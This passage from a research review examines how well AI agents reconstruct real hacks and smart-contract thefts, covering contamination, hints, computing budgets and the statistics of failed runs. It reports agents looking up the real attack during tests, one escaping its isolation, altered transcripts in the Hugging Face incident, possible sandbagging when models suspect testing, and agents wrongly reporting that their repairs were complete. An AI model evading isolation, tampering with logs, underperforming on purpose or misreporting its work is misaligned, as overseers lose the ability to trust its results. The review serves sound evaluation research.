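
Even a model's training cutoff is uncertain, because developers report their own cutoffs and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check them. Developers also keep training a model after they have collected the main body of text, and may add newer material then. Xiao and colleagues concede that some risk of contamination remains for the later thefts because accounts of them are public, which is one reason they also ran agents on 2,849 contracts with no known flaw. Peng and colleagues instead required every theft to come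 after each model's release. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) describes a retest of EVMbench by the security firm BlockSec that added incidents too recent for any tested model to have read about.

Information about a flaw may also come out before the attack that uses it. In the Equifax breach, the flaw had been public for two months before the attackers used it. A model whose training ended between the two dates could have been trained on detailed information about the flaw, even though the attack came after its cutoff. This isn't necessarily unfair, since the attackers could read about the flaw too, but the test then measures whether the model can use a published flaw rather than find an unknown one.

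Such a gap is becoming less typical. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites industry figures showing that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from around 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven now, so exploitation typically starts a week before the patch exists. Some attacks still follow the public notice, but the first attempt came only nine hours later in one of Madhavapeddy's examples and 20 hours later in another. If a model's cutoff is given only as a month, it is too coarse to separate what was published before such an attack from what was published after.

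### How much a hint gives away

Testers can also leak part of the answer in the instructions they give the agent, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a small hint may be enough. Willison, who drew attention to the case, describes him as a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy received a private report of a flaw in an OCaml library that handles web traffic. Before studying the proposed fix closely, he pointed an agent running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at the affected code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. The agent found several related flaws. It also took under a minute to write a working exploit, which it tried on his own machine.

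Madhavapeddy concludes that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for attackers to find it. But his agent had more than a rumour, because he knew which code was at fault and told the agent where to look. He didn't also run the agent without the hint, so we can't tell from this case how much the hint helped. For that comparison he cites a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had the official descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. The agents in BountyBench showed a similar gap a year later. More capable models may rely less on a description, but they also need less detail, so a vaguer hint can spoil the test.

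Within about ten minutes of Madhavapeddy publishing the proposed fix, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw. He attributes them to automated systems that watch public code for changes. The probes are evidence of how quickly a patch reveals a flaw, but the claim about rumours rests on his own experiment. Willison quotes another maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, on a related change. Craig-Wood says his file-copying program, rclone, received about 20 reports of security flaws in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

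Every reconstruction gives the agent at least a hint that a flaw exists. An agent that is given a contract from SCONE-bench and told to find and exploit a vulnerability has good reason to assume that the contract contains one. In ordinary code, most searches find nothing, and the searcher has to decide when to give up. Testers can remove this hint only by mixing in targets that have no known flaw, as Xiao and colleagues did in their separate search.

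Hints from testers don't fit neatly into the taxonomy, because in acquired contamination the model finds the answer itself rather than being given it. It seems more useful to treat hints as part of the task. A tester who names the kind of flaw can still report a meaningful result, provided the claim is about an agent that already had that information.

### Looking up the answer during the test

The clearest measurement of a leak comes from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture-capital firm. In an experiment published in April 2026, Daejun Park and Matt Gleason studied price manipulation. Many lending contracts value an asset using its current price on a blockchain exchange. A thief with a very large short-term loan can briefly distort that price, then borrow or trade at the false price. Park and Gleason chose these thefts because knowing that a price can be manipulated is very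 different from knowing how to profit from it.

The test covered 20 price-manipulation thefts on the Ethereum blockchain, taken from the DeFiHackLabs archive. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, a standard coding agent, running GPT-5.4. It received the contract's address, the starting block, ordinary programming tools and access to a public service for looking up source code. Its task was to find the price-manipulation flaw and write an exploit. Any profit above $100 on a copy of the blockchain counted as a success.

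The agent solved 10 of the 20. Park and Gleason found that it had used the look-up service to read transactions from after the starting block, including the real theft, and had modelled its own exploit on what the thief did. The exploits worked and made a profit, so the scoring rule counted them the same as independent discoveries.

Park and Gleason then limited the look-ups to source code, fixed the blockchain at the starting block and cut off the rest of the internet. The agent solved 2 of the 20, down from 10. Unless the drop was due to chance, at least eight of the original successes had depended on records of the real attack. In one case the agent bypassed the isolation and studied the real theft, after which Park and Gleason restricted its access further.

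GPT-5.4 may well have read about many of these thefts before the experiment began, since the DeFiHackLabs archive is public. If it had, its low score shows that it remembered too little to repeat them. A write-up in the training data seems to have helped this agent much less than having the record of the attack in front of it. This result comes from one model on one difficult kind of theft, and a simpler attack might be easier to recall.

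In the next stage, Park and Gleason deliberately gave the agent help. They had an AI analyse all 20 incidents, sorted the results into general patterns of attack, and turned these into a step-by-step procedure with templates. With this guidance the agent solved 14 of the 20, or 70%. They had kept the patterns general so that the guidance would not just describe individual cases, but it still covered every type of flaw in the test. They intended the result as an upper limit, to see whether an agent would still fail when it had almost all the relevant knowledge, so it is not an estimate of how the agent would do on a new theft. A criminal with expert knowledge could supply similar guidance, but would have to write it without having seen the answers.

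In all the failures, the agent identified the central weakness but did not turn it into a profitable attack. In one case it considered several sources of money separately and decided that none would cover the cost, whereas the real thief had combined them. In another it found the right approach but dropped it after underestimating how much it would earn. Park and Gleason infer that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities. The failures support the view that exploiting a flaw takes more than knowing about it. They are weaker evidence that the agent is good at finding flaws, because its instructions had already named the contract and the kind of flaw.

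The profit target also affected the result. Park and Gleason first required a profit of $10,000, and the agent often estimated that it couldn't make that much and gave up, even where the real thieves had caused losses of more than $1 million. When they lowered the target to $100, it pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. Some of that gain may come from the lower pass mark, but the agent's behaviour changed too, so a number in the instructions can alter the score even if it contains no information about the answer.

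A leak doesn't always matter this much. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an improved check found 11 questions the model had answered by an unintended route in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Finding a leak doesn't by itself show that the model's correct answers depended on it. To find out, testers have to run a matched control, which repeats the same cases with the leak closed and everything else unchanged.

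The answer may be inside the test environment, so cutting off the internet isn't always enough. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a program's version history, which can include the later change that fixed the flaw. The agent that got its flag from Wiz's own database had found another such leak. Testers can remove this material beforehand and read the transcript afterwards to see where the agent got its answer. Angulo and colleagues don't count telling the agent not to look for the answer as a safeguard, because that works only if the agent complies.

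Transcripts are less useful when an agent breaks out of its isolation, because the agent may also be able to alter them. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to monitor the isolation boundary separately. They base this part of their taxonomy on that one incident and say it shows only that such breaches are possible. The a16z crypto agent also got around its isolation, in a smaller example published three months before the incident.

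### What testers disclose

The makers of a benchmark can't guarantee that every run will be free of leaks. An agent may look up the answers in one run and have no access to them in the next, so only the people who ran the test can report what happened. Angulo and colleagues propose that testers publish a form with each score, marking each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled or unknown. They allow "unknown" because testers often have no access to the training data, and because a blank would leave readers unsure whether anybody checked.

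Two outside reviewers went through developers' system cards, benchmark papers and reports by independent evaluators to see what testers now disclose. Of the 38 documents in the final count, none fully reported how the testers had dealt with source documents in the training data, and 8% fully reported how they had dealt with events before the cutoff. In 21 of the documents, the test was one where an agent could have found answers while it ran, and one of those documents fully reported the precautions against this.

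These figures are rough. The reviewers looked at one evaluation per document, whatever its subject, so the figures apply to AI testing in general more than to reconstructions. The reviewers also disagreed often. Their agreement on acquired contamination was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and many of the disputes were about whether the agent could reach the answers at all. Testers may also have taken precautions they didn't write down.

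Such a form might change how people read results from SCONE-bench. Models solved 207 of its 405 contracts, but many of the thefts happened before the models' cutoffs, so the entry for write-ups in the training data would have to be "not controlled". Opus 4.5 solved 13 of the 20 contracts whose thefts came after its corrected cutoff. An outsider would have to put "unknown" for these, because only Anthropic can check the cutoff date.

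## How do models do on attacks they cannot have read about?

The surest way to avoid contamination is to test models on attacks that nobody had described when the models were trained. Some researchers use only incidents that happened after the release of every model they test, and others use unpublished flaws.

Suitable cases are scarce under either rule. Winfunc Research's N-Day-Bench (described in AI Beat, 2026) has a looser rule, accepting flaws disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. But only 47 of the 1,000 security advisories in its April 2026 run met the quality criteria.

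### Thefts from after the models' release

The main study of this kind is a response to EVMbench, which launched with 120 smart contract flaws. The best scores were 45.6% for detecting the flaws and 72.2% for exploiting a selected subset. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led on detection and GPT-5.3-Codex on exploitation. GPT-5, only about six months older than GPT-5.3-Codex, scores 33.3% on exploitation, according to OpenAI. EVMbench's makers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". They had some evidence for this, since GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 95.8% when they gave it detailed hints.

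Like OpenZeppelin, Peng and colleagues suspected that memorization had inflated these scores. They repeated EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, up from 14 in the original, and then built a second test from 22 new thefts.

The thefts came from two public archives, one of them run by the security firm BlockSec. Each theft had to have happened after the release of every tested model and caused a confirmed loss on a live blockchain. It also had to involve a single serious flaw in a contract whose code was available, and the attack had to work on an isolated copy. All the experiments took place between 28 February and 8 March 2026, so the thefts come from a period of about three weeks. Using thefts this recent is about the best an outsider can do to rule out write-ups of them in the training data, but it makes the sample depend on which contracts were robbed in those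 weeks.

Zhou works at BlockSec, a security firm, and Peng did the research as an intern there. Their conclusion that agents should assist human auditors but can't replace them is convenient for the firm. They have published their data and scripts, so others can check the conclusion.

In the detection test, eight agents wrote reports on the contracts, and an AI judge decided whether each report named the flaw the thieves had used. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of 20 flaws (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex found 13 of 22 (59%) at its "high" reasoning setting. The totals differ because of timeouts and grading failures, so the two did about equally well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 6 of 20. All or nearly all agents found six flaws, each of which lay within a single function, and no agent found four others. The hard cases typically involved several contracts interacting.

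The judge seems reliable, because it accepted only 3 of 120 deliberately wrong reports in a separate check. But the scoring didn't penalise false alarms, so an agent could have named the right flaw among many wrong ones and still got credit.

Seven of the eight agents did better at finding the flaws behind the new thefts than the flaws in EVMbench. Opus 4.6, for example, improved on the 47.5% it had found in EVMbench. If the EVMbench detection scores had come from memory, the agents should have done worse on the new thefts. The two sets may not be equally hard, since an EVMbench task can contain several flaws and each theft involved just one, but the results give no sign that the agents needed memory to recognise a flaw.

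By contrast, none of the 110 attempts at exploitation succeeded. Five agents each tried to carry out all 22 thefts on a copy of the blockchain from one block before the real attack. They had six hours per theft and could query the blockchain's state and test their code on the copy. An attempt counted as a success if replaying the agent's transactions left the attacker with a net profit.

The agents must have faced obstacles besides finding the flaw. Four of the five had also taken the detection test in the same configuration, and together they had named the right flaw 46 times. Peng and colleagues observed that the agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions. Others couldn't assemble the sequence of loans, permissions and other steps the attack required.

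Peng and colleagues say this contradicts EVMbench's claim that discovery is the bottleneck. It does for these thefts, but both teams may be right about their own tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.1% when Peng and colleagues ran EVMbench's exploitation tasks. Those tasks use a fresh local blockchain, so the agent doesn't have to deal with the other contracts and trading pools that surround a target on a live one.

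The figure of 0 out of 110 is also less precise than it looks, because the attempts cover only 22 thefts. With no successes in 22, the share of similar thefts that at least one of these agents could carry out, with one attempt each, might still be as high as 13%.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the scaffold only on EVMbench's detection tasks, not on the thefts. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, beat the model developers' own scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, or at most six of the 120 flaws. Four of the six comparisons used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at different reasoning settings, and most configurations had only one run. In OpenAI's own scaffold, that model scored 27.5% at the lowest reasoning setting, 21.7% at the next and 25.0% at the highest. Because scores varied this much with no clear pattern, chance could account for much of the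 apparent scaffold effect. All three scaffolds were also general coding tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a scaffold made for attacks would add. On the emulated company networks, such a scaffold added a great deal.

### Nineteen of 34 against none of 110

SCONE-bench seems to show the opposite. Three models from 2025 together robbed 19 of 34 contracts, yet five mostly newer agents failed on all 22 of the later thefts. The two tests differ in many ways:

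| | Xiao and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 |
| Attempts per contract | Up to 24 (eight per model) | 5 (one per agent) |
| Time per attempt | 60 minutes | 6 hours |
| Starting funds | 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency | Agents had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves |
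| Information supplied | Source code, balances, stored settings and details of exchanges | Access to the copied blockchain, with no hints |
| Success | A gain of at least 0.1 units | Any net profit |
| Date rule | After the models' knowledge cutoffs | After the models' release |

Some of these differences should have helped Peng and colleagues' agents, so they don't explain why those agents did worse. The models were newer and had six times as long, and even a tiny profit counted as a success.

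The number of attempts explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose every SCONE-bench contract was equally hard, the assumption most favourable to this explanation. Each attempt would then need about a 3.4% chance of success for 24 independent attempts per contract to solve 56% of the contracts. At that rate, 110 attempts should produce three or four successes, and would produce none only about 2% of the time. If SCONE-bench's true rate was at the bottom of its margin of error, 39%, the chance of no successes rises to about 10%.

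Contamination is also unlikely to explain most of it, since Opus 4.5 did no worse under its corrected cutoff.

The starting funds and the supplied information are more promising explanations. SCONE-bench's agents started with enough funds that they didn't need to borrow. Borrowing was one of the steps that Peng and colleagues' agents failed to combine. Those agents also spent hours gathering the kind of information that SCONE-bench supplies at the start. An agent that succeeds on SCONE-bench has therefore carried out less of the real attack than one that succeeds in Peng and colleagues' test.

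The choice of thefts may matter just as much. The two teams used different archives and periods, and either set of thefts could be easier. Neither team ran its agents on the other's cases, so their results can't separate the effects of the funds, the information, the scaffolds and the difficulty of the thefts.

The a16z crypto experiment fits with the lower result, since GPT-5.4 solved only 2 of 20 thefts once it could no longer look up the real attacks. But all 20 involved price manipulation, which may be harder than average.

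### Flaws that nobody had published

With ordinary software, researchers can also keep the answer from the model by testing it on a flaw they found themselves and have not yet made public. There is no real attack to reconstruct, but there is also no write-up or patch the model could have read.

In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues tested models on attacks the models could not have read about, using five pieces of software. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched during the tests. The fifth was the researchers' own variant of a communication protocol. Agents had three hours to exploit a flaw or, in separate runs, to repair it. Grading programs rather than AI judges scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Some runs included a hint about where in the code to look.

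Across the seven combinations of model and scaffold with results for both jobs, attacks averaged about 0.36 and repairs 0.19. Attack scores were higher in three pieces of software and repair scores in the other two. The models differed even more:

- Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attacks and 0.22 for repairs.
- GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 and 0.32.
- GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23.

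These results show that some 2026 models can make real progress on flaws with no published solution. They don't mean that Opus 5 breaks into 60% of such programs, because an attempt can earn partial credit and the researchers chose software in their own areas of expertise. The results also don't show that attacking is generally easier than repairing. A repair had to remove the flaw and preserve the program's normal functions, so a score of 0.2 for a repair isn't equivalent to 0.2 for an attack.

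Heldt and colleagues also tested 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, where GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. Recall of the disclosures may not explain the higher scores, because in these cases the agents had crash reports to work from, the scoring was pass-or-fail, and the flaws may have been easier. Heldt and colleagues say their comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

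Heldt and colleagues then ran 117 rounds in which a defending agent repaired the code and an attacking agent tried to defeat the repair. The attacker won 115. That overstates how often attackers got past a working repair, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program. The attacker could also read the repair. Rounds continued from earlier ones, so one weak repair could affect several results. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to tell what had happened to the repair.

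Blocking the known attack is weak evidence that a defender has removed the flaw. The researchers looked at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer succeeded and the researchers had tested at least one other. Another exploit worked at 92 of them, or 18%. Some of these were unfinished repairs, but the agents were poor judges of when they had finished. In 12 audited runs, an agent said its repair was complete and the score was known, and 9 of those runs earned less than full marks.

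A smaller test from July 2026 measured only whether AI could find an unpublished flaw. Eddie Zhang tried several tools on phpIPAM, an open-source program for managing network addresses. The flaw let certain logged-in users run files on the server that they shouldn't have been able to. PentesterLab (2026) reports that no advisory, public patch or write-up existed at the time.

Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, missed the flaw, and Strix, an autonomous agent, also missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Leading commercial models found it on only some runs. A model running on local hardware found it every time, using a simple scaffold that made it go through the code file by file.

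Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file, so the models failed mostly by not looking in the right place. The thorough search took about 120 million tokens, which is expensive on a commercial service but costs little more than electricity on a machine the tester already owns. A single flaw can't show how often this approach works, and Zhang knew the answer when he judged the results. However, the same scaffold later found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

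Neither result shows that an agent could have turned the flaw into a full attack. The phpIPAM flaw also now has a public record, MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), which may be in future models' training data, so the test can't reliably show how those models do on an unfamiliar flaw.

### Newer models

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has done much better than the models in either smart-contract comparison. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested it on the updated SCONE-bench, using 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested. It succeeded on all 12, with eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of the difference came from two contracts, Truebit and Makina. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, and no other model exploited Makina.

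Twelve successes out of 12 would be unlikely if Mythos Preview's true success rate on such thefts were below about 78%. That is far above the 13% ceiling for Peng and colleagues' agents, but the comparison has the same problems as before, because this test still used SCONE-bench and allowed eight attempts per contract. The date rule was also weaker. Some of the thefts may have happened before Mythos Preview came out, so the test relies on Anthropic's stated cutoff. The result makes it hard to argue that AI models in general can't complete recent thefts, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would have done under Peng and colleagues' conditions.

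Cheng and colleagues also estimate, from only 12 contracts, that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues compared results on older and newer thefts. Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% for identifying the flaw in thefts before 2025 and 20.9% in later ones. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. That score was the share of the real thief's profit that the agents took when they were given the type of flaw and the function that contained it. Huang and colleagues suggest that write-ups in the training data help a model name a flaw more than they help it write an exploit.

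That is plausible, but the later thefts may also have been harder to diagnose. The later group is best treated as less contaminated than the earlier one, rather than free of contamination. Huang and colleagues say that every theft from 2025 onwards came after the cutoffs of all their models, but one of those models was GPT-5.2, and OpenZeppelin says its training data runs to August 2025.

The most expensive models may have little advantage in finding flaws. The security company Aikido tested ten models on 32 freshly disclosed flaws, with three runs each, according to Executive Offense. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, found 28, more than Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. The freshly disclosed flaws were not necessarily newer than the models, but the result is consistent with Zhang's experience on phpIPAM.

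Exploitation still separates the models more clearly. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 through 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so through any of them with the same scaffold. Models could have read about these flaws, but in at least one case the method seems to have been new. The public exploits for a flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, knew of no public information about the method. He had discussed it privately with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

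Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in its system card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These two use flaws that already have patches, and ExploitBench gives the agent the patch, so the gains are clearest for exploiting known flaws. Since Opus 5 already scored 0.60 on Heldt and colleagues' unpublished flaws, Mythos 5.1 would probably do well on those too, but we can't tell from its higher scores on public flaws how much it would improve on that result.

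## What does it show when the models fail?

One working exploit on a faithful copy shows that an agent can attack that target, but a failure shows much less, because the same model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or another attempt. The difference between what testers got out of a model and what it can do under better conditions is called the elicitation gap. Peng and colleagues' agents failed in all 110 attempts at recent thefts, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the models lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

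### Computing budget

Testers have to stop an agent at some point, usually by limiting its time or the number of tokens it may process. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with Irregular to find out what agents could do with higher limits, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

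Token limits affect long attacks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a skilled human twice as long. One of AISI's practice networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million.

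An attacker can close this part of the gap by letting the model use more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on an invented company network and an invented industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular expertise from the operator. In the earlier work with Irregular, an AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a thief hoping to take $1 million could afford thousands of runs.

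More computing doesn't help on every task. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. Agents can do this in reconstructions of smart-contract thefts, by seeing whether their balance on the copy has gone up, so a model that failed within the time limit might have succeeded with more time. Time limits probably don't fully explain Peng and colleagues' result, though, because some of their agents gave up after repeated failed transactions, and a longer limit would not have helped them.

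### Tools, guidance and luck

Two results from 2026 suggest that a more elaborate scaffold does not always narrow the gap, even though a special scaffold brought large gains on the emulated company networks.

A logic bug is a flaw that makes a program break the unwritten rules of how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), by Marius Fleischer, Alex Matrosov, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, explains why these bugs are hard to find. Automated tools watch for obvious failures such as crashes, which logic bugs rarely cause, so an agent that finds one may get no clear signal that it has succeeded. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, testing on historical bugs and also searching current software for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed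 flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the searches found previously undisclosed flaws, including some in Apple's macOS, in the compiler for the programming language Rust and in eBPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the system's core.

As usual with historical bugs, the models may have seen them in training, but the ranking of the methods matters more when interpreting a failure. A plain set-up might find a flaw that a complicated one misses, so a failure with a complicated set-up doesn't necessarily show the best the model can do.

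Forescout, a security company, found that a scaffold can help a model find some vulnerabilities but cause it to miss others. Its researchers were testing OpenNDS, the software behind the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Given a plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed. The researchers then ran RAPTOR, a scaffold for security research, on the latest version, which still had the flaw. RAPTOR produced 72 alerts and discarded 66 as false. Another agent rejected four more, which left two real and previously unknown vulnerabilities. But RAPTOR missed the original flaw because it relied on conventional scanners that couldn't follow data from one programming language into another.

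Forescout's first search of OpenNDS also shows how much a model's result can depend on the number of attempts. The researchers used an old version in which they had already found serious flaws by hand, and removed several of the easier ones. They gave eight models five attempts each to find a flaw that would let an outsider run commands. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 once each, and the other five models never. If Gemini's true success rate is one in five, a single run would fail 80% of the time.

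Besides the new flaw, the models found one that Forescout had reported in 2023, but they may have partly recalled it from the public record rather than discovered it. All three models described it with a technical detail that matches that record but disagrees with Forescout's original analysis.

Expert knowledge can make an even bigger difference, as when a16z crypto's guidance raised its agent's score from 10% to 70%. Help during the attack may matter too. Gemini 3 Pro failed an exploit exercise that Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed a year earlier. Forescout's researchers had guided Gemini 2.5 Pro by hand, whereas Gemini 3 Pro worked alone. They saw cases where the model fixed a trivial mistake in a command but then didn't return to its original plan. They suggest that a human would have kept it to the plan. This is plausible, but the model and the method both changed, so the comparison can't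 separate their effects.

### Refusals and holding back

Some models fail because they refuse the task. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit exercises, yet it had the best exploitation score on EVMbench. Its zero in Forescout's exercises is evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but almost none about the model's ability. The refusals would not have protected a victim, because an attacker could have used another model, such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and which completed both exercises.

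Other agents start the attack and then give up, as a16z crypto's agent often did when its profit target was high. The transcript is more informative than the score here, because it shows whether the agent found a promising route and abandoned it.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, which could raise or lower its score. If it thinks the target is simulated, it may attack something it would otherwise leave alone, a possibility Järviniemi and colleagues investigated in Claude Mythos 5. If it suspects someone is measuring its dangerous abilities, it might instead do badly on purpose, and testers couldn't tell from the score whether it had tried its best. This makes the effect of suspicion harder to measure than that of a token limit, which testers can raise to see what happens.

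### An empty list for curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet, and its developers estimate that its code runs in thirty billion installations. In August 2026, tools from two leading AI companies found nothing more to report in curl, and another company then found six vulnerabilities. The case shows that a strong model's failure to find a flaw does not prove that there are none, although nobody was reconstructing a theft.

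*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 24 August, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on the code. The next day Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Within days, curl's security team had accepted six of the 29 reports as low-severity vulnerabilities.

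curl's own records fit this account. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, mentions a third vulnerability in the queue for the next release. When that release came out, the project published ten, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The credit for six of them rests on AISLE's account, which says that the official entries name Fort as the person who reported them.

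AISLE sells this kind of search, and Fort's post ends with an offer to audit the reader's code. The company also promotes the view that a specialised system can beat a leading model. Stenberg had published the zero before AISLE started, so AISLE couldn't have picked a weak result to beat afterwards. Fort argues that this makes the comparison unusually clean, but nobody gave the competing tools the same time, money or human help. In AISLE's customer story, Stenberg credits the company's findings partly to "a team of skilled humans". The case therefore can't show whether the difference came from AISLE's software, its staff or a bigger budget.

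The title of Fort's post also leaves out what the AI companies' tools had found earlier. In the spring, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In June, a security engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted 22 issues from that week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. The zero in August therefore meant only that Mythos had found nothing more.

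The vulnerabilities in curl's October release count against the August zero more than AISLE's six reports do. In early October, curl had another 22 vulnerabilities waiting for that release. One was high severity, and the project had published only two others that serious since 2021. AISLE says it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities in the final release.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He doesn't think Anthropic says which model the service uses. curl's code had changed since August, so some of the flaws may have been new, but it seems unlikely that all were. Within three months, then, a tool from one of the companies behind the empty lists had found vulnerabilities in curl.

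The curl case is good evidence that an empty list doesn't mean there was nothing an AI could find. But finding a low-severity flaw is far from carrying out a damaging attack, so the case isn't evidence that AI could have robbed anyone.

### What a zero can bound

Repeated failures do rule something out. If an agent fails in every one of *n* independent runs, a standard formula (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval) gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

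highest compatible rate = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

Wang and colleagues, who rebuild incidents in which AI agents did harm, use this method for rebuilds in which no harm occurred. They give a ceiling on the true rate of about 20% after 15 runs and 11% after 30. The same calculation applies when an agent never succeeds at a theft. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would still fail 15 times in a row about 3.5% of the time. The true rate may well be zero, so the ceiling shouldn't be read as an estimate of it.

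An attacker who can try again makes these ceilings less reassuring. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, the number SCONE-bench allows, if the true rate is at the ceiling:

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of success in eight attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 99% |
| 15 | 20% | 84% |
| 30 | 11% | 62% |
| 100 | 4% | 26% |
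| 290 | 1.3% | 10% |

An agent that fails 15 times in a row could still be one that would usually succeed at least once in eight attempts. Five failures rule out very little. In Forescout's search of OpenNDS, the five models that never succeeded could have had the same true success rate as Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2, which succeeded once each.

The formula is also valid only if the runs are a fair sample of whatever the claim is about. Fifteen runs against a copy of one theft sample only what the agent does on that copy. Suppose an agent could easily carry out half of all recent thefts and had no chance at the other half. If the tester chose one of the impossible cases, all 15 runs would fail, and so would 1,500 more, even though the agent's success rate across thefts was 50%. To learn about thefts in general, testers need many different thefts rather than more runs on the same one, which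 is why Peng and colleagues' 110 attempts count as only 22 cases.

Results don't carry over reliably between models either. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. So an older model might succeed on an incident where the newest one fails.

Finally, the ceiling applies only to the conditions of the test. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a limit on the harm rate of that particular build. On AISI's 20-hour network, a thousand failed runs with 10 million tokens each would put the ceiling below 0.4%, but only for agents with that budget. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete the network, so those runs would provide very little evidence about an attacker willing to pay for more.

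### Can any failure count against the claim?

A serious objection is that if testers can blame every failure on too little effort, no result could refute the claim that AI could have carried out an attack. A success would confirm the claim, and a failure would only lead to calls for a bigger budget or a better scaffold.

The objection is right about the unlimited claim that some AI system, with enough effort, could have carried out the attack. That claim is close to unfalsifiable, and failed reconstructions shouldn't be expected to settle it. Published work responds by making a narrower claim that states how much effort went into the test and what kind of attacker it represents.

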